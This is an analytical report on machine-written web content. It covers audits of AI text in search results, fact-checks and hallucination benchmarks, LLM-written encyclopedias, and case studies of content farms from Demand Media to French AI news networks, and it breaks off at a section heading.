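Graphite, which found that about half of new articles are machine-written, found a much smaller share in search results. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, it collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 searches in June 2025. Using much the same standard as its count of new articles, it found that the machine-written share was 14% overall and 7% in first place. An earlier Graphite study, *AI Content & Search*, found 12% with a different detector, after excluding about 40% of the pages as too ambiguous to classify.

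Graphite also compared one machine-written and one human-written page for each search that returned both. The human-written pages ranked significantly higher. The comparison controls for search topic, but not for the age of the sites or the number of links they had. Visokay and colleagues found that machine text was rarest on the best-linked sites, so a ranking based on links would favor human writing even if it didn't factor in who wrote a page.

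The detector's mistakes make the gap look smaller than it is. Graphite puts the detector's false positive rate at 4.2% and its false negative rate at 0.6%. Correcting for these errors lowers the overall share from 14% to about 10%, and the share in first place from 7% to about 3%.

Ahrefs and Semrush, which sell software for search marketing, ran similar audits. Ahrefs' older audit, *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings (600,000 Pages Analyzed)* (Ong, 2025), examined top-20 results. Its newer audit, *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content (331k Pages Studied)* (Law, 2026), used top-10 results from June 2026. Semrush's audit, *Does AI content rank well in search?* (Loktionova, 2026), covered only pages with "/blog/" in their addresses, which would exclude most dictionaries and glossaries.

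Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector, ran the audit whose searches most resemble reference lookups. *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* tracks 500 informational searches, such as "what are carbohydrates" and "how to screenshot on mac". The machine-written share of results was 19.1% in January 2025. A later Hindi edition, *Google खोज परिणामों में AI सामग्री की मात्रा*, gives 17.31% for September 2025. The trend is less reliable than the level because the share jumped from 11.5% to 18.0% between September and October 2024, and a new version of the detector could explain that jump as easily as a change at Google could.

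| Audit | Date of results | Pages counted | What counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Amount of AI Content in Google Search Results* | January 2025 | Articles in the top 20 | Detector score of at least 0.5 | 19.1% |
| Graphite | June 2025 | English articles on the first two result pages | More than half AI | 14% |
| Ong | Published July 2025 | Pages in the top 20 | Entirely AI | 4.6% |
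| Loktionova | November 2025 | Blog pages in first place | Labeled AI, not human or mixed | 9% to 10% |
| Law | June 2026 | Pages of 350 words or more in the top 10 | At least 80% AI | 8.4% (first place) to 11.7% (tenth) |

To include pages that never reach the top 10, Law also took a separate sample with one page per site. Google had indexed 49% of the pages with little AI text and 40% of those that were at least 80% AI. Pages with less AI text also appeared in results two to three times as often as those with more. Law thinks that quality falls as AI use rises and that Google responds to the quality. That is plausible, but as Search Engine Journal points out, the pages in these samples were not evaluated for originality or factual accuracy.

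### Why the audits seem to disagree

"43.8% of searches" and "14% of articles" sound like opposite findings, but most of the difference comes from the unit of count. A search counts toward the first figure if even one of its ten results qualifies. If each result has a 14% chance of being machine-written, the chance of at least one among ten is

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78

On this measure, Graphite's figure would be 78%, higher than Bing's 43.8%. If only five of the ten results are articles, Graphite's figure falls to 53%. Machine-written pages also tend to cluster on certain topics, which would lower that figure further.

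The 2,470 machine-dominant sites in Bing's results appeared an average of 6.1 times each, or about 15,000 times in total. If 10,000 searches returned 20 results each, those appearances would make up about 7.5% of the 200,000 results. The share is about 14%, the same as Graphite's figure for Google, when counting only results from sites that the system could score.

The share of pages counted as AI-generated also depends on the definition. In Ong's sample, 4.6% of pages were entirely AI text, 12.4% were at least 71% AI text, and 86.5% contained some. The last figure depends heavily on the detector, which may mistake a little ordinary human prose for AI text.

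Google and Bing appear to treat machine-written pages about the same way once those pages reach the results. If Law's sample has equal numbers of pages at each position, pages that were at least 80% AI had an average position of 5.8 in Google's top 10, and other pages averaged 5.5. That gap of 0.3 places in a list of ten is proportionally close to Bing's gap of 0.5 places in a list of twenty. It also implies a correlation of only about 0.03 between position and machine authorship. Ong found a correlation of 0.011 and called it effectively zero, so the results of the two Ahrefs audits are closer than their wording suggests. Graphite and Loktionova found a steeper decline near the top, with machine-written pages about half as common in first place as lower down.

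Nobody has run the same searches on both engines and scored the results with the same detector, and doing so has become harder. Goodwin (2026), in *Semrush confirms 'poisoned' Google results are impacting SEO tools*, reports that companies tracking Google rankings have been getting inaccurate results since September 2026. One of them, Nozzle, estimates in *Poisoned Google SERPs* that Google swapped the results on 22.6% of 29.9 million result pages it served to such trackers. The audits in the table predate this, but a repeat could measure results that no reader sees.

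Graphite's finding also looks like weaker evidence of a filter given the age of the pages. Half of new articles may be machine-written, but many articles in search results predate ChatGPT. If a third of the ranking articles were newer than ChatGPT and 40% of those were machine-written, a search engine that ranked articles without regard to authorship would show about 13% machine-written articles, close to the 14% that Graphite found. Traffic matters more to the articles' owners than rank, and Graphite has not measured whether machine-written articles get as much of it as human-written ones.

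The choice of searches probably affects an audit's findings too. In Graphite's study, the share of articles that were more than 90% AI ranged from 4.5% for food to 14.1% for productivity. A wikiHow title is a question that at least one site has already answered, and keyword lists consist mostly of common searches. None of the audits focused on rare or garbled words like "lrtsjerk", for which the machine-written share of results could be close to 100%.

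## Fact-checks of machine-written text

Machine-written pages in search results would do little harm if they were accurate. AI detectors can't measure accuracy, so someone has to pick out claims and look them up. This is slow, so fact-checks cover far fewer pages than counts of machine-written text do.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, checked claims from new websites of every kind. They sampled pages that the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, first stored in 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with at most one per site, and kept English pages whose longest paragraph had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector labeled the sampled page as written or assisted by AI for about 35% of new sites, up from none before ChatGPT.

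For the fact-check, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five specific claims from each page, such as dates and statistics, and skipped opinions and vague remarks. Fifty people hired through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, each checked the claims from five pages. They searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence, or having conflicting evidence. The average checker took 41 minutes, or about 100 seconds per claim if every page yielded five.

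Dolezal and colleagues found a correlation of −0.19 between the amount of AI text on the web each month and the share of claims that were refuted. The correlation should be positive if AI text made the web less accurate. Even if the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 27% of the time (p = 0.27).

In a survey for the same paper, however, 75.1% of 303 American adults agreed that they were encountering false information more often as AI content spread. (The published shares for agreement, neutrality and disagreement add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.) The survey and the fact-check could both be right, because the survey was about what people come across, while the fact-checked sample gives a new site with no visitors the same weight as a popular one.

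### How large a difference the check could detect

The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that 50 checkers with five pages each covered only about 250 sites. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped, so the number of different pages may be closer to 200. That is six to eight pages a month over 33 months, or 30 to 38 claims a month if each page yielded five.

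To see what so few pages can reveal, assume that 5% of claims on human-written pages are false and 10% of claims on machine-written ones. Nobody has measured these rates. When the machine-written share rises from zero to 35%, the error rate for all new pages should rise from 5% to

0.65 × 5% + 0.35 × 10% = 6.75%

That is an increase of 1.75 percentage points over the whole period. With 35 claims a month, the typical size of the monthly error from chance alone is

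√(0.05 × 0.95 / 35) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points, about twice the rise that the researchers were looking for. The real noise is probably larger, because a careless page tends to contain several errors.

Under these assumptions, the expected correlation is about 0.13, but with 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The fact-check would therefore have detected a doubling of the error rate about one time in ten. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if roughly 30% of the claims on machine-written pages were false.

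A measured correlation of −0.19 over 33 months is compatible with true values from about −0.50 to 0.16. If the true value were 0.16, claims on machine-written pages would be false about 7 percentage points more often than claims on human-written ones, or somewhat more if errors cluster on pages. The data are therefore compatible with 5% of human-written claims and 10% of machine-written claims being plainly false, but they are hard to reconcile with a machine-written rate of one third.

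Dolezal and colleagues could have learned more from the same checks. They compared months with one another, although they also knew which pages the detector had flagged. If about a sixth of the checked pages were machine-written, comparing the share of claims refuted on flagged and unflagged pages would have detected the assumed doubling more than half the time, as long as errors did not cluster much. They report similar comparisons for tone (machine-written pages were far more cheerful) and for how much pages resemble one another, but not for errors. They also don't report how often two checkers agreed about a claim, though they made the assignments overlap to measure this.

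A bigger limitation for reference pages is that only refuted claims counted as errors. A fact-checker would probably have marked an invented definition of "lrtsjerk", for example, as lacking evidence. Dolezal said in an interview quoted by The Decoder that AI might be increasing the number of unverifiable claims without increasing the number of false ones. A page of generalities would not add to the error count either, because GPT-4o-mini would extract few or no claims from it.

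### How often current models guess

Tests of language models can't replace fact-checks of pages, but they are much larger. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in six fields, which include health, law and business. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, has since removed questions that had become too easy. The firm's best-known result from the test is the "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

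hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes right answers and measures only what a model does when it fails to give one, so a model that got 99 questions right and guessed wrongly on the hundredth would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). In November, it put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

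The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives the share of *all* questions that a model answered wrongly, which is much lower than its hallucination rate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
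| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it has fewer gaps to guess in.

Even the "wrong" column is not an error rate for published pages. The test consists of hard questions, whereas an ordinary article on a well-known subject is full of easy facts. The test also measures what a model can recall, whereas a site owner can let the model search the web. But many owners presumably use cheaper models than these. The results also go out of date quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

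The table can be used to estimate what an owner gains when a model guesses. Suppose an owner requests one entry per question and publishes every full answer. Gemini 4 Carbon would supply about 63 entries per hundred questions, 7% of them wrong, while Fable 5.2 would supply 91, 13% of them wrong. If right and wrong entries attract the same traffic, the owner would earn over 40% more from Fable 5.2's entries, but a reader who opens one would be nearly twice as likely to be misinformed.

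Other tests come closer to published pages by breaking a long answer into separate claims and checking each one. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts three such tests of seven models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 series. Without web access, error rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* shows a range of 0.6% to 5.7% with web access, though for only five of the seven models. Web access seems to prevent many errors, but a single search, at OpenAI's price of one cent, would raise the cost of a two-cent entry by half.

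### Encyclopedias written by language models

An encyclopedia that a language model writes from memory is the closest thing to a content farm that researchers can check in bulk. For *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote roughly a million articles, starting with one on the American engineer Vannevar Bush. Each article linked to other subjects. Software removed duplicates and unsuitable topics, and the model then wrote articles on the rest. The model could not search the web, and nobody edited its work.

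To check an article, a second model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracted up to ten claims and compared them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject or, if there was none, with pages from 133 vetted websites such as government sites and news agencies. The software searched for this evidence using only the subject's name, so that errors in the article could not influence the search. According to a follow-up paper, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), checking a million articles this way would be expensive, so the public audit covers 2,010 subjects and 20,092 claims.

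On subjects that Wikipedia covers, the evidence supported 68.4% of GPT-5 mini's claims and refuted 1.2%. The other 30.5% were unverifiable. Dolezal and colleagues counted only the refuted claims as errors. Counting the unverifiable ones as well would raise the error rate to nearly a third, and the true rate could lie almost anywhere between 1.2% and that figure. Many unverifiable claims may be correct, since Wikipedia leaves out a great deal and may give a detail in a different article from the one the software retrieved.

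When the vetted websites had usable evidence on a claim about a subject missing from Wikipedia, they supported the claim 57.6% of the time. Content farms face less competition on such subjects, which made up 43% of those GPT-5 mini selected to write about.

The 1.2% figure is less certain than it looks. A person reviewed 99 of the judging model's verdicts on claims about subjects in Wikipedia, 33 each of supported, refuted and unverifiable, and found only 24 refuted claims in total. False claims that the model accepted could matter more, because supported claims are far more numerous. If one in 33 of them were false, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to 3.3%. In a separate trial to choose the settings, which used 500 articles written by the same model, 89.5% of claims were supported, 4.5% refuted and 6.0% unverifiable. The split between false and unverifiable claims therefore seems to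 depend heavily on which subjects a researcher picks or how much evidence is available.

Even so, the audit shows why exam scores are a poor guide to published text. GPT-5 mini's 68.4% is more than 21 points below its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Exam questions cover things that the question writers thought of and could look up, while a model writing an article picks its own details, many of which are hard to confirm.

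#### Grokipedia

Researchers have studied Grokipedia more than any other machine-written encyclopedia, but they have mostly examined its sources and politics. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025. By mid-January it had more than six million articles, according to EDMO, a European network that monitors disinformation. Many carry the label "Fact-checked by Grok". Musk has said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, went through the top million Wikipedia articles, adding, changing and deleting material.

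An error rate averaged over whole entries would understate the problems in text that doesn't come from Wikipedia. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that more than half of the entries largely follow Wikipedia, sometimes word for word, and volunteers have already checked much of that text. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, looked at passages that depart from Wikipedia and found additions that the cited sources did not support, additions without any source, and misleading or opinionated claims.

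Comparisons of sources cover far more articles. Trinity College Dublin describes a study that compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts and found that a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) includes a later comparison of 200 articles on core topics, collected in September 2026. In 88% of the pairs, academic works made up a smaller share of the citations on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Grokipedia also had fewer citations per thousand words. These figures are not error rates, because a weakly sourced sentence can still be true.

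Saeed and Razniewski took the 1,000 most-edited English Wikipedia articles that also exist on Grokipedia, had their own system write about the same subjects, and checked its articles and Grokipedia's against Wikipedia. Their system's articles were rated more factual than Grokipedia's, though their wording was only about half as similar to Wikipedia's. This is surprising, since text copied from Wikipedia should do well when checked against it. One possible reason is that Grokipedia's articles are longer than Wikipedia's and include details that Wikipedia omits. A checker would find no support for those details even if they were true.

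Grokipedia has also changed since most of this work. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study of political leaning in 1,394 pairs of articles, found that version 0.1 was much wordier than version 0.2. All the earlier studies it reviews used version 0.1.

Unlike most content farms, Grokipedia's software started with a good source. A farm that paraphrases Wikipedia would also inherit its accuracy, at least until Wikipedia corrects something. A farm that works from a list of search queries, as Newton suspects the lrtsjerk sites do, is more like LLMpedia.

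### What people get wrong

Whether machine-written pages make readers worse off depends on what they replace. The fairest comparison would be with the low-paid writers content farms used before language models, who also had little time to check facts. But the available human baselines mostly come from much more careful publications.

Wikipedia is the best studied of these. In 2014, *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* compared Wikipedia's German articles on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles were 99.7% accurate, and the results for English were similar. About 1.7% of LLMpedia's verifiable claims were false, nearly six times Wikipedia's 0.3%. That ratio is only suggestive, because the Wikipedia study covered drugs that every medical student learns about, while LLMpedia covers whatever topics GPT-5 mini generated.

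The drug study also measured omissions, which the audits of machine-written text do not. Wikipedia contained 83.8% of the information in the textbooks, but only 68% of their information on how the body absorbs and processes a drug. The public-health review *Wikipedia* describes an earlier test in which Wikipedia's drug articles had few factual errors but answered only 40% of a set of questions, compared with 82.5% for Medscape, a reference site for doctors. A guide that leaves out a dangerous drug interaction can hurt a reader as much as one that gets it wrong. Yet every claim in it could pass a check like those of Dolezal and colleagues and Saeed and Razniewski, because both start from the claims in the text.

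*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that since language models appeared, researchers have concentrated on the models' mistakes and done little direct work on people's. The paper uses corrections to newspaper articles, including those in the Japanese business daily *Nikkei*. Corrections show what kinds of mistakes journalists make, but not how often they make them, because they cover only mistakes that somebody noticed and the newspaper acknowledged.

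People also overlook errors when they check. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which eight experienced Wikipedia editors looked for statements that contradicted the rest of the encyclopedia, in articles that the researchers knew contained several. Each editor spent half an hour with an AI tool that highlights likely contradictions and half an hour with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the highlighting tool. The group was small, but the result suggests that careful people miss many errors without such a tool. The paid checkers in the Internet Archive study, at 100 seconds per claim, probably missed some too.

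That study includes a small sample of roughly the right human baseline. Its first four months, August to November 2022, came before ChatGPT, when people wrote nearly all new websites, good and bad. At six to eight pages a month, that period provides perhaps 140 claims. If 5% of them were refuted, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range is too wide to show whether machine-written pages are better or worse than the pages they replaced.

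### Glossaries and definitions

None of these fact-checks sampled glossary entries or definition pages, and two used methods that exclude many such pages. Dolezal and colleagues dropped any page without a paragraph of at least 100 words, which excludes a 60-word definition and probably many how-to guides made up of short steps. Saeed and Razniewski filtered out general terms such as "engineer" because these produce thin, repetitive articles, so LLMpedia contains little of the ordinary vocabulary that fills most glossaries.

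PhantomBench comes closer to measuring the error rate of a typical glossary because it tested models on definitions. But all of its terms were invented, so its results are nearer to a worst case than to that rate.

A fairly modest study could measure that rate. To have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 10% from one of 5%, a researcher needs about 430 claims from machine-written definitions and 430 from human-written ones. If a short definition yields two claims, the study needs 215 pages of each kind, and perhaps somewhat more because errors cluster within pages. At 100 seconds per claim, checking all 860 would take about 24 hours.

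Choosing the human-written pages for comparison would be harder. A comparison with Merriam-Webster would show how far machine-written glossaries fall short of a good dictionary, while a comparison with content farms from 2015 would show whether readers are worse off than before. The researcher would also need a separate verdict for terms that nobody uses. Otherwise an invented word with an invented meaning would again count as unverifiable, and the study would leave out the errors most typical of these sites.

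## Case reports of individual sites and networks

For a few content farms, company filings and reporters' investigations give some figures for what pages cost and earned, along with specific mistakes and who noticed them. Fact-checkers who sample pages don't collect these figures. The first farm described here predates language models and paid people to write.

### Demand Media

Demand Media, a California company founded in 2006, owned eHow, which held over 3 million articles by early 2012, most of them how-to guides. According to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2011, its annual report to American regulators, software analyzed what people searched for and estimated whether an article on each topic would attract advertisers and whether the company could produce it cheaply enough. The company aimed to create only content with a predicted return above a minimum. Freelancers claimed titles from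 a list, and editors checked the facts and references.

The company presented this as a remedy for the "incomplete or inaccurate information" people often found online. Fortune (2010) called quality "a tertiary consideration at best" in the same business and reported pay of $5 to $15 per article. Fortune (2011) put the average at $15 to $20.

At a 2026 rate of $5 per thousand visits, a $15 article needs 3,000 visits to cover the writer's fee, or only 50 a month over five years. Demand Media could wait that long because its old articles kept earning. *Will an IPO Still Be In Demand* (Los Angeles Business Journal, 2011) explains that the company spread the cost of each article over five years in its accounts for this reason, while most online publishers deducted the cost immediately.

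The writer's fee also limited which questions the company would answer. It would have paid a writer $15 to define "lrtsjerk" only if its software predicted at least 3,000 visits, whereas a page generated for two cents needs four visits. Three million articles would cost $45 million at $15 each, but $60,000 at two cents each.

Demand Media depended on Google for readers and money. Its arrangements with Google, mainly for advertising, supplied 29% of its revenue in 2010 and 33% in 2011. In 2011, Google changed its ranking to demote sites with repetitive content. The Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter* reports that Demand Media's eHow had several articles on the same topics, such as how to tell whether a Rolex is fake.

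Estimates of the damage vary because they measure different things:

- Demand Media itself said in May 2011 that visits to eHow from search engines had fallen by 20% since the first of two Google updates, according to TLD Investors (2011), a blog about web addresses.
- Sistrix, a search consultancy, estimated a 66% drop in eHow's search visibility over two months. Adweek's *Demand Media* covers the company's objection that such reports significantly overstated the decline.
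- The measurement firm comScore counted 75.5 million visitors in January 2011 and just under 57 million in July, a fall of about 25%.

A visibility score estimates how prominently a site appears in search results, so it can fall much further than the number of visitors. The company's own 20% was an early figure, and in its annual report it later acknowledged a "substantial reduction" in visits from Google to its sites.

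The company removed thousands of redundant articles, halved its spending on cheap how-to guides and began requiring expertise from their writers. In October it warned freelancers that eHow assignments would be scarce for the "foreseeable future". Google had demoted content for being repetitive, not for being false, but the demotion still led the company to look for better-qualified writers.

Demand Media as a whole kept growing in 2011, when its revenue rose 28% to $324.9 million, according to *Demand Media sees record revenue and page views*. That total includes a large business selling web addresses, so it doesn't show what eHow earned. Despite the growth, the company lost $6.4 million in the last quarter of the year.

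### CNET's finance explainers

CNET, an American technology news site, had a reputation to protect and editors to help protect it. In November 2022 it began publishing machine-written explainers on personal finance, which are reference pages in the strict sense. Their titles included "What Is Compound Interest?" and "How Much Should You Keep in a CD?" (a CD is a type of savings deposit). They appeared over two months under the byline "CNET Money Staff", which Gizmodo noted did not directly credit a machine.

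In January 2023 the news site Futurism revealed that CNET was publishing AI-written articles and found errors in one of them. *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories* (Roush, 2023) reports that CNET's editors then reviewed all 77 articles and corrected 41 of them (53%). According to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*, editor-in-chief Connie Guglielmo said that a "small number" needed substantial correction and others had minor problems such as incomplete company names and vague wording. CNET also edited some articles for plagiarism.

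One correction ran to more than 160 words. The Desk found that it replaced "APR" with "APY", two different ways of stating an interest rate. An annual percentage yield, or APY, includes the interest that a deposit earns on earlier interest during the year, while an annual percentage rate, or APR, does not. A 5% rate paid monthly gives

(1 + 0.05 / 12)^12 − 1 ≈ 5.12%

On $10,000, the difference is only about $12 a year. But people who look up compound interest are asking about exactly this. A competent finance editor would know the two terms and should also catch an incomplete company name. Copied phrases are harder to spot by eye, though plagiarism software can find many of them.

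Editors had handled every article before publication. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* (2023) reports that they generated drafts with the AI tool and then edited and expanded them. So human review does not guarantee the accuracy that the economic models assume it provides, because an editor who receives a fluent draft may polish its style without checking each statement.

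The 53% is a share of articles, and the share of false claims would be much lower. If each article made 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 3.7% per claim would put at least one error in 53% of articles. Some of the corrections only addressed vague wording. The 77 articles were about 1% of what CNET published in that period, and some 7,600 other pieces would need the same review before anyone could say whether the machine-written ones were worse.

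CNET did not disclose what the explainers earned. Red Ventures, which owned CNET at the time, also owned Bankrate and CreditCards.com and used AI on its other sites. Comparison sites like these commonly earn a commission when a reader opens an account, and CNET's explainers may have worked the same way. If one reader in a thousand opened an account and brought in a hypothetical $50, a page would earn $50 per thousand visits. A $10 human check would need 200 extra visits to pay for itself, compared with 2,000 at the $5 advertising rate.

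CNET paused the AI tool but intended to resume using it eventually, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. As in Klein and Leffler's model, CNET's reputation restrained it only once somebody noticed the problem, in this case a reporter at a rival publication.

### Exceljet and Causal

Exceljet is a website that explains how to use Microsoft Excel. David Bruns has run it since 2012 and came to make a full-time living from its roughly 1,800 pages. Jake Ward, a search marketer, used those pages as a free list of topics for his client Causal, which sells business-planning software.

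Business Insider's *Inside the first 'SEO heist' of the AI era* (2023) describes how Ward and a business partner downloaded Exceljet's sitemap, a directory of the site's pages, and fed the pages' addresses into AI writing tools, which generated articles on the same subjects. An address ending in "sum-function", for example, is enough to identify the subject. Demand Media had needed software and search data to find questions worth answering, but Ward took them from a competitor who had spent ten years working them out.

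On November 24, 2023, Ward announced on X that 1,800 articles had "stolen" 3.6 million visits in 18 months and were bringing in 490,000 visits a month. These figures are the operator's own. Business Insider cited estimates from Ahrefs, which show Causal's search traffic rising from fewer than 10,000 visits a week in May 2022 to more than 600,000 a week in October 2023.

The two accounts conflict. Six hundred thousand visits a week is about 2.6 million a month, five times what Ward boasted of. Ward may have counted only the copied topics, while Ahrefs estimated traffic to the whole site. Or Ahrefs' estimates may have been monthly totals, updated every week, that Business Insider mistook for weekly ones. In either case, the rise was about sixtyfold.

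Exceljet's audience fell from about 2 million users a month in 2022 to just over 1 million in 2023, according to Bruns. If Ward's monthly figure is right, the copied articles explain at most half of that loss, even if all their visitors would otherwise have gone to Exceljet. Bruns had also been rebuilding the site, and Google had changed its ranking several times.

Bruns found factual errors in some of Causal's articles. One article described an Excel feature that does not exist. Google had quoted that passage in a featured snippet, the box above the other search results, so readers saw the invented feature before any correct explanation. Some of them presumably looked for it in Excel and didn't find it, but that did not stop Google from featuring the passage.

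Ward defended the campaign on X, arguing that most sites already pay low-cost writers who know nothing about the subject to recycle whatever ranks well. He added that AI was "smarter than 99%" of these writers. His description may fit many content farms, but the site he copied belonged to a specialist. Bruns has since begun using ChatGPT to check finished articles for typing errors and faulty logic.

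Soon after the post went viral, Causal's traffic fell 69% by Ahrefs' estimate, from more than 610,000 visits in early October 2023 to about 190,000 by mid-December. Patrick Stox of Ahrefs could not confirm a penalty but said that little else, apart from deleting many pages, could cause such a fall. Google declined to comment on the site. The figures end too early to show whether Exceljet recovered its readers.

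It is also unclear whether the campaign made money. Causal sells planning software, which people looking up a spreadsheet formula may not need. The visits were useful to Ward, who could show them to future clients.

### An owner of lapsed web addresses

Nebojša Vujinović, a Serbian DJ, buys the lapsed web addresses of closed businesses and publications because other sites still link to them. In *Meet the Serbian DJ Running an AI Clickbait Business*, a 2024 radio interview by On the Media, he gives the example of a closed restaurant with links from the *New Yorker* and the BBC. He says he buys one to ten such addresses a day.

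His purchases include The Hairpin (a defunct blog with a devoted following), a former Vatican site, and the English-language address of *Apple Daily*, a Hong Kong newspaper that closed after the authorities arrested its founder and froze its assets. His staff fill the sites mainly with ChatGPT articles. Kate Knibbs, who profiled him for *Wired*, says that a batch of 12 posts used to take four hours and now takes 40 seconds. The old pace was 20 minutes per post, about as long as the human check in the page-level example.

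Vujinović claims to own more than 2,000 sites, and Knibbs confirmed at least a few dozen. Vujinović thinks his most popular site, the former women's magazine The Frisky, may earn $100,000 a year, though the interviewers could not verify this. At $5 per thousand visits, that would take 20 million visits a year, but he needs fewer because sex toy makers pay for sponsored posts and advertisements on the site. Much of its search traffic comes from people looking up bra sizes, so sponsors are paying to reach readers who came with an ordinary reference question.

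The Hairpin's owner told Knibbs that his staff check facts, but she doesn't know how thoroughly. She thinks the checks exist partly to keep out anything offensive enough to alienate advertisers. Such checks protect ad revenue, since an advertiser can see an offensive page and leave, but they don't make a definition more accurate. The site's new posts include many dream interpretations, which no fact-checker could confirm or refute.

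Vujinović also publishes on health, where mistakes can do more harm. In 2023, NewsGuard found another health site, MedicalOutline.com, which has no known connection to him. Gizmodo reports that the site published an article called "Can lemon cure skin allergy?" that began "As an AI language model", followed by a statement that it could not give medical advice. Nobody seems to have read the first sentence before publishing it, and similar pages may get just as little review. Advertisements for health products appeared beside the article, so the page could earn money without answering the question.

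His sites were already losing visitors in 2024. Knibbs thinks this was because people had worked out that a machine wrote the sites. That is plausible, but a change in Google's ranking could have had the same effect.

### The French networks

The largest investigation covers news sites in France. Manach, a journalist who tracks machine-written sites for the technology publication Next, had found about 70 by early 2024. His list reached 8,900 by December 2025 and, according to Acrimed's *« Sites d'actu » générés par IA*, 18,000 by November 2026. Part of that increase comes from more searching, so the list doesn't show how fast the number of sites grew.

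Most of the owners specialize in search marketing. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) describes their two sources of income. Some sites sell or exchange links that raise other sites' rankings. Others try to get into Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles on Android phones and in Google's apps, and earn money from AdSense when people click through. Discover's readers have not asked a question, so this business differs from answering lookups, but several of the false stories could have answered such a question.

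Some of the false stories announced that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025 or stop grandparents from sending money to their grandchildren. Another claimed that the state was raiding people's savings to pay for the war in Ukraine. Human journalists elsewhere repeated some of the falsehoods, including an invented rule that cars over ten years old would soon need an annual inspection. Manach told Jordaan that one owner's sites had falsely accused large supermarkets of selling carcinogenic meat and rotten food washed with bleach.

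These stories are the best evidence among the cases that a false article can earn more than an accurate one. An accurate article on banknotes would report that nothing is changing, and few people would open it. Manach says that frightening titles attract more clicks and that some owners knowingly publish false news for that reason. Others, he says, leave the fabrication to the language model, which produces alarming details unprompted. Both explanations are his judgment, and comparing clicks on true and false articles from one site would test them better.

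These sites publish too many articles for people to check. Next found one site that copied and reworded up to 6,000 articles a day. Checking that many at 20 minutes each would take 250 people working eight-hour days. One local news site admits in its legal notice that a program writes its articles, that nobody reviews them before publication and that they may contain errors.

#### Audience and income

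*Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) reports that machine-written news sites reached 15.7 million people in October 2025. One publisher's sites reached 7.3 million. The figures come from Médiamétrie, which collects data from the devices of about 20,000 panel members, so unlike most such figures, they do not depend on the sites' owners. On an average day, visitors opened 4.4 million pages and spent 25 seconds on each, compared with 68 seconds per page on news sites in general. In 77% of cases, they had been on a Google service just before.

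GESTE, a French association of online publishers, reports in *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) that the sites' monthly audience had grown to 23 million by April 2026. Google still accounted for over 60% of their traffic, and Meta for 17%, up from 10%.

At $5 per thousand page views, 4.4 million pages a day would bring in about $22,000 a day for all the measured French sites together. Manach told Jordaan that two owners earned more than $2 million in three months from a single English-language site promoted by Discover. If that is right, that one site also earned about $22,000 a day, as much as the rough estimate for the whole French group.

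The English site would have needed 400 million page views in three months to earn that much at $5 per thousand views, or about 65 million at $31, the top of the range in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*. Advertising prices vary a lot by country, so the claim could be true, but the site was clearly exceptional.

Manach also theorizes that it succeeded because readers spent a long time on a deceptive article, examining it and writing complaints, and Google's software treated the extra time as a sign of interest. If he is right, an obvious falsehood can gain readers because people object to it. Most machine-written news pages get no such attention, as the 25-second average shows.

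#### Established names

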